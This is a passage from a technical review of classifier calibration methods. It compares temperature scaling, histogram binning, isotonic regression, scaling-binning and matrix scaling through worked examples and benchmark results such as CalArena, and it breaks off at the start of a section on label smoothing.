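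Part of the advantage in the last two rows comes from the training objective. Guo, Tao and colleagues optimise a smoothed ECE with 15 bins and then report ECE with 15 bins, which favours their method. When they trained the same network on NLL, the ECE for ViT-B/16 was 3.62%, hardly better than the 3.73% from one temperature fitted on NLL. In a similar run for another vision transformer, ViT-B/32, the NLL kept falling for all 80 passes over the data, but the ECE began to rise after the 30th. On ViT-B/16, one temperature fitted on the smoothed ECE reached only 3.08%, so reaching 0.48% required both the flexible temperature and the new objective. They accept that their method targets reliability and may not give the best probabilities by every measure.

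*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds a temperature for each input without training a network to predict it. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The method searches for the temperature at which the probabilities of the labels in the set add up to that frequency. This constrains only the set's total probability, so the top class can still have the wrong confidence.

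### Fitting the temperature near a decision threshold

A user who acts on probabilities may need them to be accurate only in a certain range. If missing a cancer is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, referring every patient whose probability of cancer exceeds 0.1 minimizes expected harm. An error in a stated probability between 0.05 and 0.15 can then change a decision, while a patient with a stated probability of 0.7 gets a referral even if the true probability is 0.9.

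McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, apply this idea to photographs of skin lesions. Hospitals differ in how they weigh missed cancers against false alarms, but McKenna and Carse assume that all of them consider a missed cancer worse, which puts every plausible threshold below 0.5. They therefore fit the temperature only on calibration images with a predicted probability of cancer below 0.5. Changing T never moves an image across 0.5 in a two-class problem, so the selection stays fixed during the fit.

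For an EfficientNet, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE for predictions below 0.5 from 0.0264 to 0.0080, and the restricted fit reduced it to 0.0058. Above 0.5, the restricted fit had a higher ECE than ordinary scaling, 0.0287 against 0.0135, but still improved on the uncorrected 0.0525. For a ResNet-101, the two fits were almost the same, with ECEs of 0.0161 and 0.0151 below the threshold. In a version with seven types of lesion, the restricted fit used only images that the network had assigned to a benign type. It slightly improved calibration for those images without worsening it for the others.

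The gain is modest and comes from one dataset and two network designs. It also depends on knowing the thresholds in advance. McKenna and Carse suggest that a system fitted this way should report numerical probabilities only in the range where it is well calibrated, and elsewhere state just that cancer is more likely than not.

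## Histogram binning

Histogram binning estimates a separate frequency for each range of scores, so unlike a single temperature, it can correct a classifier that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. However, it needs enough calibration examples in every range.

### The algorithm

Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, proposed the method for problems with two classes, positive and negative. It has four steps:

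1. Run the classifier on the calibration set and sort the examples by their score for the positive class.
2. Cut the sorted list into B bins and store the scores at the boundaries.
3. In each bin, divide the number of positive examples by the total number of examples.
4. For a new input, find the bin that contains its score and output the frequency for that bin.

The bins can have equal widths, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or equal numbers of examples. Zadrozny and Elkan used ten bins with equal counts. Equal-width bins are simpler. However, overconfident models put most scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves few examples in the middle bins (Viti and Holler, 2026, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*).

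Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains 50 calibration examples, of which 36 are positive. Every score in the bin then becomes 36/50 = 0.72, whether it was 0.81 or 0.89. The standard error of this frequency is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.06, so the true frequency could plausibly lie between 0.60 and 0.84. With 1,000 examples and the same share of positives, the standard error would be about 0.014 and the plausible range 0.69 to 0.75.

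Zadrozny and Elkan developed histogram binning for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. Real features are usually correlated, so naive Bayes counts some evidence more than once and gives scores that are too extreme, though it often ranks cases well. They tested histogram binning on the records of past donors to a charity, about 5% of whom gave again. A letter cost $0.68, so writing to a person was worthwhile only if the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeded $0.68.

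On 96,367 test records, the raw scores had a Brier score of 0.1011, worse than the 0.0960 from predicting the overall donation rate for everyone. Binning lowered the Brier score to 0.0953 and raised the profit from the mailing from $9,531 to $14,642. Mailing everyone would have earned $10,560. The profit changed much more than the Brier score because each mailing decision depends on whether the probability is above a threshold.

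Zadrozny and Elkan fitted the bins on the same examples they had used to train the classifier. They considered this safe for naive Bayes, but advised using separate data for most other methods. For example, a neural network that has memorised its training set would make almost no errors on it, so bins fitted to that set would not correct the network's overconfidence on new data.

### Choosing the number of bins

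With 1,000 calibration examples, a single bin gives a precise frequency but assigns the same probability to every case. Twenty equal-count bins preserve more of the differences between cases, but each frequency is estimated from only 50 examples. With one bin per example, each output is a single label, 0 or 1. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025) note in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* that this fits the calibration set perfectly but generalises badly.

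To quantify this trade-off, suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are already correct, so that any change makes them worse. Binning then adds squared error to the probability in two ways: it replaces different scores with their average, and it estimates that average from a finite sample. The table gives both errors, in thousandths, for 1,000 calibration examples.

| Bins | Error from averaging scores | Error from sampling | Total |
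|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.85 | 4.18 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.68 | 2.51 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 8.34 | 8.37 |

For n examples and B bins, the total is approximately 1/(12B²) + B/(6n), which is lowest when B is the cube root of n. That gives 10 bins for 1,000 examples and 20 for 8,000, so doubling the number of bins takes eight times as much data. Real scores are rarely spread evenly, and van der Laan and Alaa suggest choosing the number by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the bins on part of the data and tests them on the rest.

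### The shape of the output and the cost in refinement

Binning replaces a continuous range of scores with at most B values. Cases in the same bin get the same probability, while two nearly equal scores on either side of a boundary can get quite different ones. With ten bins, roughly 9,600 of the charity's test donors shared each probability, so the charity could not use the binned scores to identify the best prospects within the top tenth.

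Neighbouring bins can also have outputs in the wrong order. If the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 contains 37 positives among 50 examples, its output is 0.74, higher than the 0.72 for the bin above it. Such reversals are common when bins are small. If the true frequencies are 0.70 and 0.75 and each bin has 50 examples, the lower bin gets the higher output about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 examples per bin, this happens less than 1% of the time.

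A reversal does not by itself raise the refinement error, because the two bins still have different outputs, but merging cases does. Suppose half the cases in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a score of 0.82 and are positive 64% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.87 and are positive 80% of the time. The average frequency is again 0.72.

| Output | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
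|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, 0.82 and 0.87 | 0.0373 | 0.3904 | 0.4277 |
| Binned, exact frequency | 0 | 0.4032 | 0.4032 |
| Binned, frequency from 50 examples (average) | 0.0081 | 0.4032 | 0.4113 |

Binning raises the refinement error by 0.0128 but lowers the calibration error by more, so the Brier score improves. If the network had output 0.64 and 0.80 for these cases, its Brier score would have been 0.3904, and binning would have made it worse.

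*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal-count binning works nearly as well as the best non-decreasing correction in two-class problems, given enough data and bins. The same binned predictions achieve this for every bounded proper scoring rule, even when that correction is chosen specifically for the rule. These rules include the Brier score but not NLL.

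For example, a hospital might refer every patient whose estimated probability of cancer exceeds 0.1. A non-decreasing correction crosses 0.1 at a single score, so only the bin containing that score can include both patients who are referred and patients who are not. With ten equal-count bins, this affects at most about a tenth of the patients. Gopalan and colleagues extend the result to corrections that cross each threshold a limited number of times.

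Histogram binning can also make the average NLL infinite. A bin with no positives outputs 0, and a single positive case that later falls into it is enough to cause this. Laplace smoothing, mentioned above as a remedy for fitted temperatures of zero, prevents the problem. For a bin of 50 cases with no positives, adding one invented positive and one invented negative raises the output to 1/52 ≈ 0.02.

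### More than two classes

The usual extension to multiple classes fits one binning per class. For class k, it bins the network's probability for k, treating examples of class k as positives and all others as negatives. The frequencies for an example may not add up to one, so the last step divides each by their sum.

Binning each class separately and then renormalising can change the predicted class. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the corresponding bins have frequencies of 0.38, 0.46 and 0.12. These sum to 0.96, and dividing by the sum gives 0.396, 0.479 and 0.125. The prediction moves from class 1 to class 2. This is an improvement if the network favours class 1 too much, but sampling noise in either bin could produce the same switch. Renormalising also moves each probability away from the frequency measured in its bin, so guarantees for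 the separate binnings no longer apply to the final output.

The problem gets worse with more classes. With 5,000 calibration images, five from each of 1,000 classes, and ten equal-count bins per class, the top bin for "goldfish" contains 500 images, of which at most five show a goldfish. An image in that bin therefore gets a goldfish probability of at most 0.01, even if the network is certain that it shows a goldfish. The average image falls into the top bin of 100 different classes, and many of those classes end up with equal or nearly equal probabilities. Equal-width bins can separate the images that the network is certain about, but a class's bin from 0.9 to 1 may then contain only a few images.

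A practitioner who needs only top-label calibration can bin the network's confidence in its predicted class and count a prediction as positive if it is correct. This leaves the network's predicted class and accuracy unchanged. It pools all the predicted classes, but one can also fit separate bins for each.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression also outputs a step function, but it chooses the bins from the labels and never reverses the order of two scores. A standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with one bin per example and merges neighbouring bins whenever the lower-scoring bin has the higher frequency of positives. In the earlier example, it would merge the bins with 37 and 36 positives into one bin of 100 examples with a frequency of 0.73.

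The method needs no preset number of bins, and van der Laan and Alaa report that its average squared calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/3). However, it can create very small bins, particularly at the ends of the range. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, describe the method as powerful but prone to overfitting on smaller datasets.

### Guarantees from a finite calibration set

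The standard error describes a typical deviation in one bin. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proves a bound that covers all the bins at once. The bound holds for any classifier and any data distribution, provided the calibration examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. It no longer applies if, for example, the share of positives later changes.

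The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality. For m independent labels in a bin, the chance that the observed frequency misses the true one by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). If this chance is α/B for each bin, the chance that any of the B bins misses by more than ε is at most α. Equal-count binning leaves at least ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 usable examples in each bin, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so

ε = √( log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ).

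With 5,000 examples, ten bins and α = 0.1, ε is about 0.073. In at least 90% of such calibration sets, all ten outputs will be within 0.073 of the true frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas call this conditional calibration. Their weaker property, marginal calibration, requires only that the output for a random new case is within ε of the true frequency with probability 1 − α. For example, a classifier might output 0.2 for 90% of cases, where the true frequency is 0.3, and 0.8 for the rest, where it is 0.6. This classifier is marginally calibrated with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, but conditional calibration requires ε = 0.2.

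The proof is difficult because the algorithm uses the same examples to place the boundaries and to estimate the frequencies. An earlier guarantee avoided this by splitting the calibration set in two, but it required about 17,500 examples for marginal calibration with ten bins and ε = α = 0.1. Gupta and Ramdas show that splitting is unnecessary. Once the boundary scores are known, the scores between two boundaries behave like independent draws from that range, so only the labels of the boundary examples need special treatment. Their bounds require about 1,500 examples for marginal calibration with a version of the algorithm that adds a tiny random number to keep the bin outputs distinct, and 2,900 for conditional calibration with the original algorithm.

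Most of this reduction comes from a tighter proof. On records of credit card defaults, splitting the data in half doubled the number of examples needed to meet the marginal target, from 500 to 1,000. The old bound implied a much larger increase.

For α = 0.1, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. These numbers are lower than the cube root of n because the guarantee has to hold for every bin, not just on average. Giving each bin the same number of examples also helps meet this requirement. In their credit experiments, equal-width binning and isotonic regression did well on marginal calibration but failed on conditional calibration, because both created bins with few examples and large errors.

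Temperature scaling cannot have a distribution-free guarantee whose ε shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Gupta and Ramdas cite an earlier theorem that any method with such a guarantee must produce a countable set of outputs, which in effect means binning. Bounding the error of temperature-scaled probabilities therefore requires some assumption about the distribution, though this does not make them worse on real data.

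### Two probabilities instead of one

Venn calibration, introduced by Vovk and colleagues in 2003, gives a guarantee without any ε. It does the binning twice, with the new case added to the calibration set as a negative the first time and as a positive the second. If the new case falls in the bin with 36 positives among 50, the two estimates are 36/51 ≈ 0.706 and 37/51 ≈ 0.725. Whichever estimate uses the true label is perfectly calibrated on average over calibration sets and new cases. Van der Laan and Alaa extend the method to other prediction tasks.

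The user does not know which one that is. The width of the interval between them shows how much a single example can change the estimate. It is 0.02 here, but with 720 positives among 1,000 examples, the two probabilities would be 0.719 and 0.720. The interval is not a confidence interval for the true frequency, and here it is much narrower than the standard error of 0.06 would imply.

### Measuring the remaining error

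Binned outputs also make calibration error easier to check, because a tester can group cases that received exactly the same probability. This avoids the underestimate that Kumar and colleagues found for continuous outputs. The measured error converges to the true error as the number of test cases grows.

With few test cases, chance still inflates the measured error. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology that subtracts an estimate of this inflation from each squared gap. Suppose 50 new cases receive the probability 0.72 and 40 of them are positive. The squared gap is (0.80 − 0.72)² = 0.0064. The correction subtracts 0.80 × 0.20 / 49, or about 0.0033, which leaves 0.0031. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a given relative accuracy, the uncorrected estimate needs test cases in proportion to the number of bins, B, and the corrected one in proportion to √B, apart from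 logarithmic factors.

A tester who wants to know only whether the error exceeds some limit faces a separate choice of bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) derives the largest number that keeps the combined probability of a false alarm and a missed error below R:

N = ⌊ n²ε⁴ / (8 [Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²) ⌋

Here n is the number of test cases, ε is the error to detect and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 10,000 cases, ε = 0.05 and R = 0.1, the formula allows 28 bins, but with 5,000 cases it allows only 7. The paper recommends using as many bins as the formula allows, since fewer bins may hide miscalibration. The formula is an approximation for large samples.

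### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues combine a fitted curve with binning to get measurable outputs from less data. Their scaling-binning method divides the calibration set into three parts:

1. On the first part, fit a smooth curve from scores to probabilities, such as the logistic curve of Platt scaling, by minimising the squared error.
2. Apply the curve to the second part and choose boundaries that put equal numbers of examples in each bin.
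3. Apply the curve to the third part and output the average value of the curve in each bin.

Histogram binning would average the labels in the last step instead of the curve's values. Steps 2 and 3 here do not use labels. Labels are all 0 or 1, so in a bin where 72% of them are 1, they have a standard deviation of 0.45. The curve's values in the same bin might range only from 0.70 to 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Averaging 50 of these values gives a sampling error of 0.002, compared with 0.06 for 50 labels. The curve has its own error, but all the bins share one curve, so that error does not grow with the number of bins.

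With B bins, histogram binning needs on the order of B/ε² examples to reduce the calibration error to ε, while scaling-binning needs on the order of B + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 bins and ε = 0.05, these expressions equal 40,000 and 500. The actual requirements also depend on unknown constants, so these figures indicate only how the two methods scale.

With enough data, scaling-binning is guaranteed a squared calibration error of at most twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus ε². If no curve in the family fits well, more data will not help. Gupta and Ramdas object that for some distributions every one-to-one curve is badly calibrated, whereas histogram binning does not depend on a curve.

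With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, Kumar and colleagues found that scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. Histogram binning had only ten examples per bin in that comparison, far fewer than Gupta and Ramdas recommend. In Gupta and Ramdas's credit experiments, which used ten bins, scaling-binning was close to the best method with 1,000 examples, but histogram binning beat it with 7,000. The theory predicts this, since more data reduces the effect of noise in the labels but not the misfit of the curve that scaling-binning fits.

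### Dependent, dispersed and mislabelled data

Image segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, for example tumour or healthy tissue. Fifty scans can supply millions of labels, but neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Viti and Holler replace it with a bound that includes an estimate of how strongly each pixel's label influences the others. If that influence adds up to R pixels instead of one, the variance term in the bound grows by a factor of R². They still obtain tight guarantees from as few as 50 images because there are so many pixels.

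In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Binning suits this setting because each participant can send only the numbers of positives and negatives in each bin. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*, found that a simple version with one binning per class reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the participants had very different mixes of classes. They attributed the drop to overfitting to those local mixes, so the result is weak evidence about binning on pooled data. A weighted version worked better than the simple one and outperformed scaling methods when the mixes differed strongly. When they added random noise to protect individual users, temperature scaling did better than binning because the noise distorted the bin counts.

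Histogram binning also assumes that the calibration labels are correct. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study annotators who label a fraction *a* of true negatives and a fraction *b* of true positives as positive. If the true frequency of positives in a bin is *m*, the expected observed frequency is *a* + (*b* − *a*)*m*. With *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.85 and *m* = 0.72, the expected observed frequency is 0.64, and collecting more labels of the same quality will not move it towards the true 0.72.

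Their correction inverts the formula and outputs (observed frequency − a) / (b − a), limited to between 0 and 1. They estimate a and b from how often different annotators agree. On four tabular datasets with simulated annotators, uncorrected binning raised the ECE on three and barely lowered it on the fourth, while corrected binning lowered it on all four. On census income data, the ECE was 6.6% before binning, 9.2% after uncorrected binning and 0.8% after corrected binning.

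The correction assumes that annotators are equally reliable on easy and hard cases of the same class, which was true of the simulated annotators but may not be of people. It also magnifies sampling noise because it divides by b − a. In the example with 50 cases, the standard error rises from about 0.06 with perfect labels to 0.09 with one annotator's corrected labels, even if a and b are known exactly.

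## Temperature scaling and histogram binning compared

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with histogram binning on neural networks in 2017 and found that temperature scaling performed better. A 2026 benchmark with nearly a hundred times as many experiments mostly supports this result, but only under the Brier score, since binning often looks better on ECE.

### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues tested six post-hoc methods on 19 network-dataset pairs, 15 with images and four with text. The calibration sets ranged from 872 film-review sentences to 25,000 ImageNet photographs. For histogram binning, they fitted separate bins for each class and renormalised the results. The table shows six of the pairs. ECE and test error are in percent, and each group of three numbers gives the results for the uncorrected network, temperature scaling and binning, in that order.

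| Data and network | ECE | Test error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 / 1.86 / 4.36 | 22.3 / 22.3 / 48.1 | 0.90 / 0.87 / 1.45 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 / 1.26 / 2.66 | 27.8 / 27.8 / 34.8 | 1.50 / 1.04 / 1.44 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85 / 2.02 / 6.48 | 44.9 / 44.9 / 54.1 | 1.66 / 1.66 / 2.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 / 0.83 / 0.58 | 6.2 / 6.2 / 6.5 | 0.33 / 0.21 / 0.25 |
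| 20 News (articles, 20 categories) | 8.02 / 4.11 / 3.60 | 20.1 / 20.1 / 25.1 | 0.79 / 0.74 / 1.05 |
| Reuters (articles, 8 topics) | 0.85 / 0.91 / 1.75 | 3.0 / 3.0 / 7.8 | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.24 |

When Guo and colleagues applied histogram binning to an ImageNet classifier, it lowered the ECE slightly, to 4.36%, but more than doubled the test error, because the class with the highest renormalised frequency often differed from the one originally predicted.

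Temperature scaling had the lower ECE in 14 of the 19 pairs. Binning had the lower ECE on 20 News, the five-class version of the film reviews, and three image pairs, although the paper states that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks. Temperature scaling had the lower NLL in all 19 pairs, and in 13 of them binning gave a higher NLL than no correction.

Both methods raised the ECE on Reuters. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.06 percentage points on 2,189 test articles, which is far too small to distinguish from chance, and slightly lowered the NLL. The network was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct. Histogram binning failed more clearly on LeNet, where it raised both the ECE and the error rate of a network that needed only a mild correction.

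### Vector and matrix scaling

Guo and colleagues also tested two linear corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own scale and shift, and matrix scaling also lets a high logit for "cat" raise the probability of "dog". Temperature scaling is a special case of both, so either one can fit the calibration set at least as well.

Vector scaling's extra parameters barely improved calibration on test data. It learned nearly the same scale for every class, which made it close to using a single temperature. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, its ECE was 1.32%, against 1.26% for temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that network miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

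Matrix scaling did much worse on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100 it raised the ResNet-110's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49% and its test error from 27.8% to 38.8%, and on ImageNet the fit did not converge. This is because of the number of values it has to fit. The binning column assumes ten bins per class.

| Data | Calibration images | Temperature | Vector | Binning | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
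| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 110 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,100 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,001,000 |

Matrix scaling has two parameters for every calibration image on CIFAR-100, so it can fit noise in the calibration set. On CIFAR-10, where it has 110 parameters, its NLL for the ResNet-110 was 0.205, slightly better than the 0.210 from temperature scaling. This suggests that the form of the correction was sound but that CIFAR-100 had too few calibration images to fit it.

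### Structured matrix scaling

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, kept the flexible form and added penalties against overfitting. They begin with a simple case in which one temperature is not enough. Suppose that in a two-class problem the network's logit x has a normal distribution within each class, with means m₊ and m₋ and standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋. By Bayes' theorem, the correct log-odds of the positive class are ax² + bx + c, where

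a = 1/(2σ₋²) − 1/(2σ₊²)

b = m₊/σ₊² − m₋/σ₋²

and c depends on the means, the standard deviations and the share of each class. Temperature scaling fits b and sets a and c to zero. If the two standard deviations are equal, a is zero, but c is still log(π₊/π₋) + (m₋² − m₊²)/(2σ²), where π₊ and π₋ are the class shares. Nothing guarantees that this vanishes.

With more classes, the same argument leads to matrix scaling if the logits have the same covariance in every class, and to an even larger quadratic model if the covariances differ. The quadratic model has about K³ parameters for K classes, so Berta and colleagues used it only for two classes. On 104 two-class tabular datasets, it lowered the Brier score by 0.0034 on average, compared with 0.0018 for temperature scaling.

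For more classes, their method first fits a temperature, which brings the logits of different networks to a common scale. It then multiplies the rescaled logits by a matrix I + diag(v) + M and adds a vector b. Here I is the identity matrix, v adjusts the scale of each class, and M, which has zeros on its diagonal, lets one class affect another. The fit minimises

NLL + (K/n)(‖b‖² + ‖v‖²) + (K(K − 1)/n)‖M‖²

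where n is the number of calibration examples. If data are scarce, the penalties push b, v and M towards zero and leave something close to temperature scaling. With 5,000 calibration images, the weight on M is 0.018 for ten classes and 1.98 for a hundred, so the method allows much less interaction between classes on CIFAR-100. Structured vector scaling is the same method without M.

The penalties improve matrix scaling. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-110, ordinary matrix scaling raised the NLL by 35.4, while structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608. Temperature scaling lowered it by 0.602, so for this network Guo and colleagues were right that a single parameter achieves nearly all of the improvement. But on a LeNet trained on the same images, structured matrix scaling lowered the NLL by 0.273, about twice as much as temperature scaling, which lowered it by 0.134. On 65 tabular datasets with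 more than two classes, structured matrix scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0046 on average, against 0.0024 for temperature scaling, and had a significantly better NLL than every other method compared.

Berta and colleagues also found that the public temperature scaling code from the 2017 paper did not always converge. On their tabular data, it raised the Brier score by 0.0112 on average, whereas a correct implementation lowered it. The original team has since fixed the code, but any study that used the faulty version as a baseline will have understated how well temperature scaling works.

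### CalArena

The same four researchers then built CalArena, the largest comparison of post-hoc methods so far. Its seven parts contain 1,791 experiments, each using one model's stored predictions on one dataset. About three quarters come from TabRepo, a collection of predictions by classical models such as boosted trees on tabular data. Others come from TabArena, which covers newer tabular models, and the remaining 41 use images.

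Berta and colleagues compare methods by how much each one reduces the Brier score on each test set. A method's win rate is the share of the other methods it beats in an experiment, averaged over experiments. They include the uncorrected model in the comparison, so its win rate indicates whether correction is worthwhile.

Correction helps little on two-class TabRepo data, where the uncorrected models have a win rate of about 0.5 and the best method reaches only about 0.6. For the newer two-class tabular models, three methods exceed 0.7 while the uncorrected models stay below 0.5. Image classifiers benefit most. Their uncorrected win rate is below 0.2 in both the two-class and multiclass cases, while the best methods reach more than 0.8 with two classes and almost 0.95 with several.

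The next table gives the average reduction in the Brier score and in ECE, both multiplied by 100. Negative numbers mean the correction made the metric worse. Each group lists temperature scaling, binning with equal-width bins and binning with equal-count bins.

| Benchmark | Experiments | Brier score reduction | ECE reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 832 | 0.24 / 0.08 / −0.44 | 0.67 / 2.13 / 2.44 |
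| TabArena, two classes | 314 | 0.14 / −0.02 / −0.30 | 0.63 / 1.22 / 1.27 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 2.81 / 0.36 / 2.60 | 2.24 / 3.42 / 2.44 |
| TabRepo, more classes | 520 | 0.41 / −0.13 / −4.39 | 1.12 / 1.26 / 0.34 |
| TabArena, more classes | 84 | −0.02 / −0.42 / −1.81 | 0.08 / 0.20 / −0.91 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | 4.09 / 0.29 / −5.10 | 8.58 / 5.12 / 6.69 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 0.32 / −11.04 / −65.06 | 3.20 / −2.90 / 2.84 |

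Temperature scaling has the better Brier score in every row. Equal-count binning, the version with the strongest guarantees, makes the Brier score worse in six of the seven rows. It comes close to temperature scaling only on two-class image problems, where the networks are calibrated badly enough to leave much room for improvement and each bin estimates only one frequency.

The averages on tabular data are small compared with the variation between datasets. For example, the 95% interval for temperature scaling on two-class TabRepo data is 0.24 ± 0.39. The ImageNet result for binning is much too large to be explained by uncertainty of this size.

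At least one other method beats temperature scaling in every part of the benchmark. With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling lowers the Brier score by 0.63 on TabRepo and 5.17 on images (in the table's units), while temperature scaling lowers it by 0.41 and 4.09. Ordinary matrix scaling raises it by 0.04 and 10.12. On TabArena, where there is little to correct, structured matrix scaling lowers the score by only 0.02.

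Matrix methods are impractical on ImageNet, where structured vector scaling performs about as well as temperature scaling (0.33 against 0.32). Ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution, does best, at 0.42. But it lowers the NLL less than temperature scaling does, so the best method can differ even between two proper scoring rules.

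### Why the ranking reverses

On two-class TabRepo data, equal-count binning ranks first of 20 entries on ECE and last on the Brier score. This is partly because ECE averages the absolute gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, while the Brier score squares them. If every probability is off by 0.03, the ECE is 0.03, but removing the error lowers the two-class Brier score by only 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. If the bins that remove this error also merge cases whose true frequencies have a standard deviation of 0.05, the merging raises the Brier score by 2 × 0.05² = 0.0050. Binning then reduces the ECE to zero but worsens the Brier score by a net 0.0032.

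Changed predictions matter far more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, equal-count binning lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points but improved the ECE by almost as much as temperature scaling did. A hypothetical 1,000-class network that is right 80% of the time, always with a confidence of 0.85, and spreads the remaining probability thinly has an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of about 0.36. If binning turns it into a classifier that is right 6% of the time with a confidence of 0.06, the ECE drops to zero and the Brier score rises to about 1.00.

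*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) gives an extreme example of this on two-class tabular problems. It ranked 21 models before any correction, including one that always predicts the class frequencies. That model had the best average rank on a measure related to ECE, but on NLL it beat only a few weak models.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections are better than step functions. As evidence, they compare isotonic regression with a variant that joins its steps with straight lines. The variant does better on both sets of two-class tabular data, lowering the TabRepo Brier score by 0.30 instead of 0.23. But on two-class images, ordinary isotonic regression does better, with a reduction of 3.02 compared with 2.60. Flat steps discard information, but other losses can be larger.

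### Calibration data and the number of classes

Binning each class separately leaves few positive examples per class. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports about 25 per ImageNet class in a calibration set of 25,000 images, whereas temperature scaling uses all 25,000 to fit a single parameter.

The number of classes affects other methods in the same way. In *CalArena*, a smooth curve fitted separately to each class beats structured matrix scaling more often than not on TabRepo datasets with three classes. Structured matrix scaling gains the advantage as Berta and colleagues add datasets with four, five and six classes. More calibration data favours flexible methods. In the two-class experiments, the quadratic correction performs about as well as temperature scaling on small calibration sets and better on larger ones.

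Binning's poor record may be partly due to how researchers extend it to multiple classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, tested it on four networks each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Binning had a higher classwise calibration error than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases with renormalisation, but a lower error in all eight without it. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the errors were 0.0050 for temperature scaling, 0.0053 for binning with renormalisation and 0.0027 for binning without it.

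This is a reasonable argument for binning when someone needs the probability of one particular class. It does not overturn the CalArena ranking, because the unnormalised outputs no longer add to one and the error metric does not measure refinement. The choice of networks also somewhat favoured binning, since they had been trained on the Brier score and temperature scaling barely changed the calibration of two of the four designs.

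The other option described earlier is to bin only the confidence in the predicted class. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that this significantly improves binning on image and text classifiers. However, it does not adjust the probabilities of the other classes, of which ImageNet has 999.

Holding out data for calibration leaves less for training, which can make the model worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that correction usually raised the NLL of CatBoost, a strong boosted-tree model. But they trained each corrected model on fewer examples than its uncorrected counterpart, so the effect of the correction can't be separated from that of the smaller training set. They did not test temperature scaling or histogram binning, but the same trade-off applies to any post-hoc method. TabRepo reduces the problem by using cross-validation, which gives every training example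 a prediction from a model not trained on it.

### Limits of the benchmark

CalArena runs every method with fixed settings. Histogram binning always starts from ten bins, whether a calibration set has hundreds of examples or tens of thousands, and tuning the number of bins might narrow its deficit. Tuning might also improve methods with adjustable penalties. The TabRepo calibration data had already been used to tune the models and decide when to stop training them, so the models could look better calibrated on that data than on new data.

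The benchmark targets full calibration, so its ranking may not hold for a user who needs only the confidence in the predicted class. It does not test binning of that confidence alone, the version best suited to such a user. It also contains no language models, and Berta and colleagues expect only a few of the methods to be usable for next-word prediction because it involves so many classes.

The researchers who ran CalArena also invented structured matrix scaling, and they had checked its default penalties on TabRepo data. The method's lead on TabRepo data is therefore weaker evidence than its lead on images, which they did not use in that check. The image lead comes from 20 experiments.

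## Label smoothing

Label smoothing counters overconfidence during training instead of correcting it afterwards. Ordinary training uses a hard target, which gives the labelled class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to make an image classifier more accurate, and it lowered the error rate on ImageNet from 23.1% to 22.8%. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) showed that it also affects calibration.

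### The smoothed target

With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target for class k is

y′ₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K,

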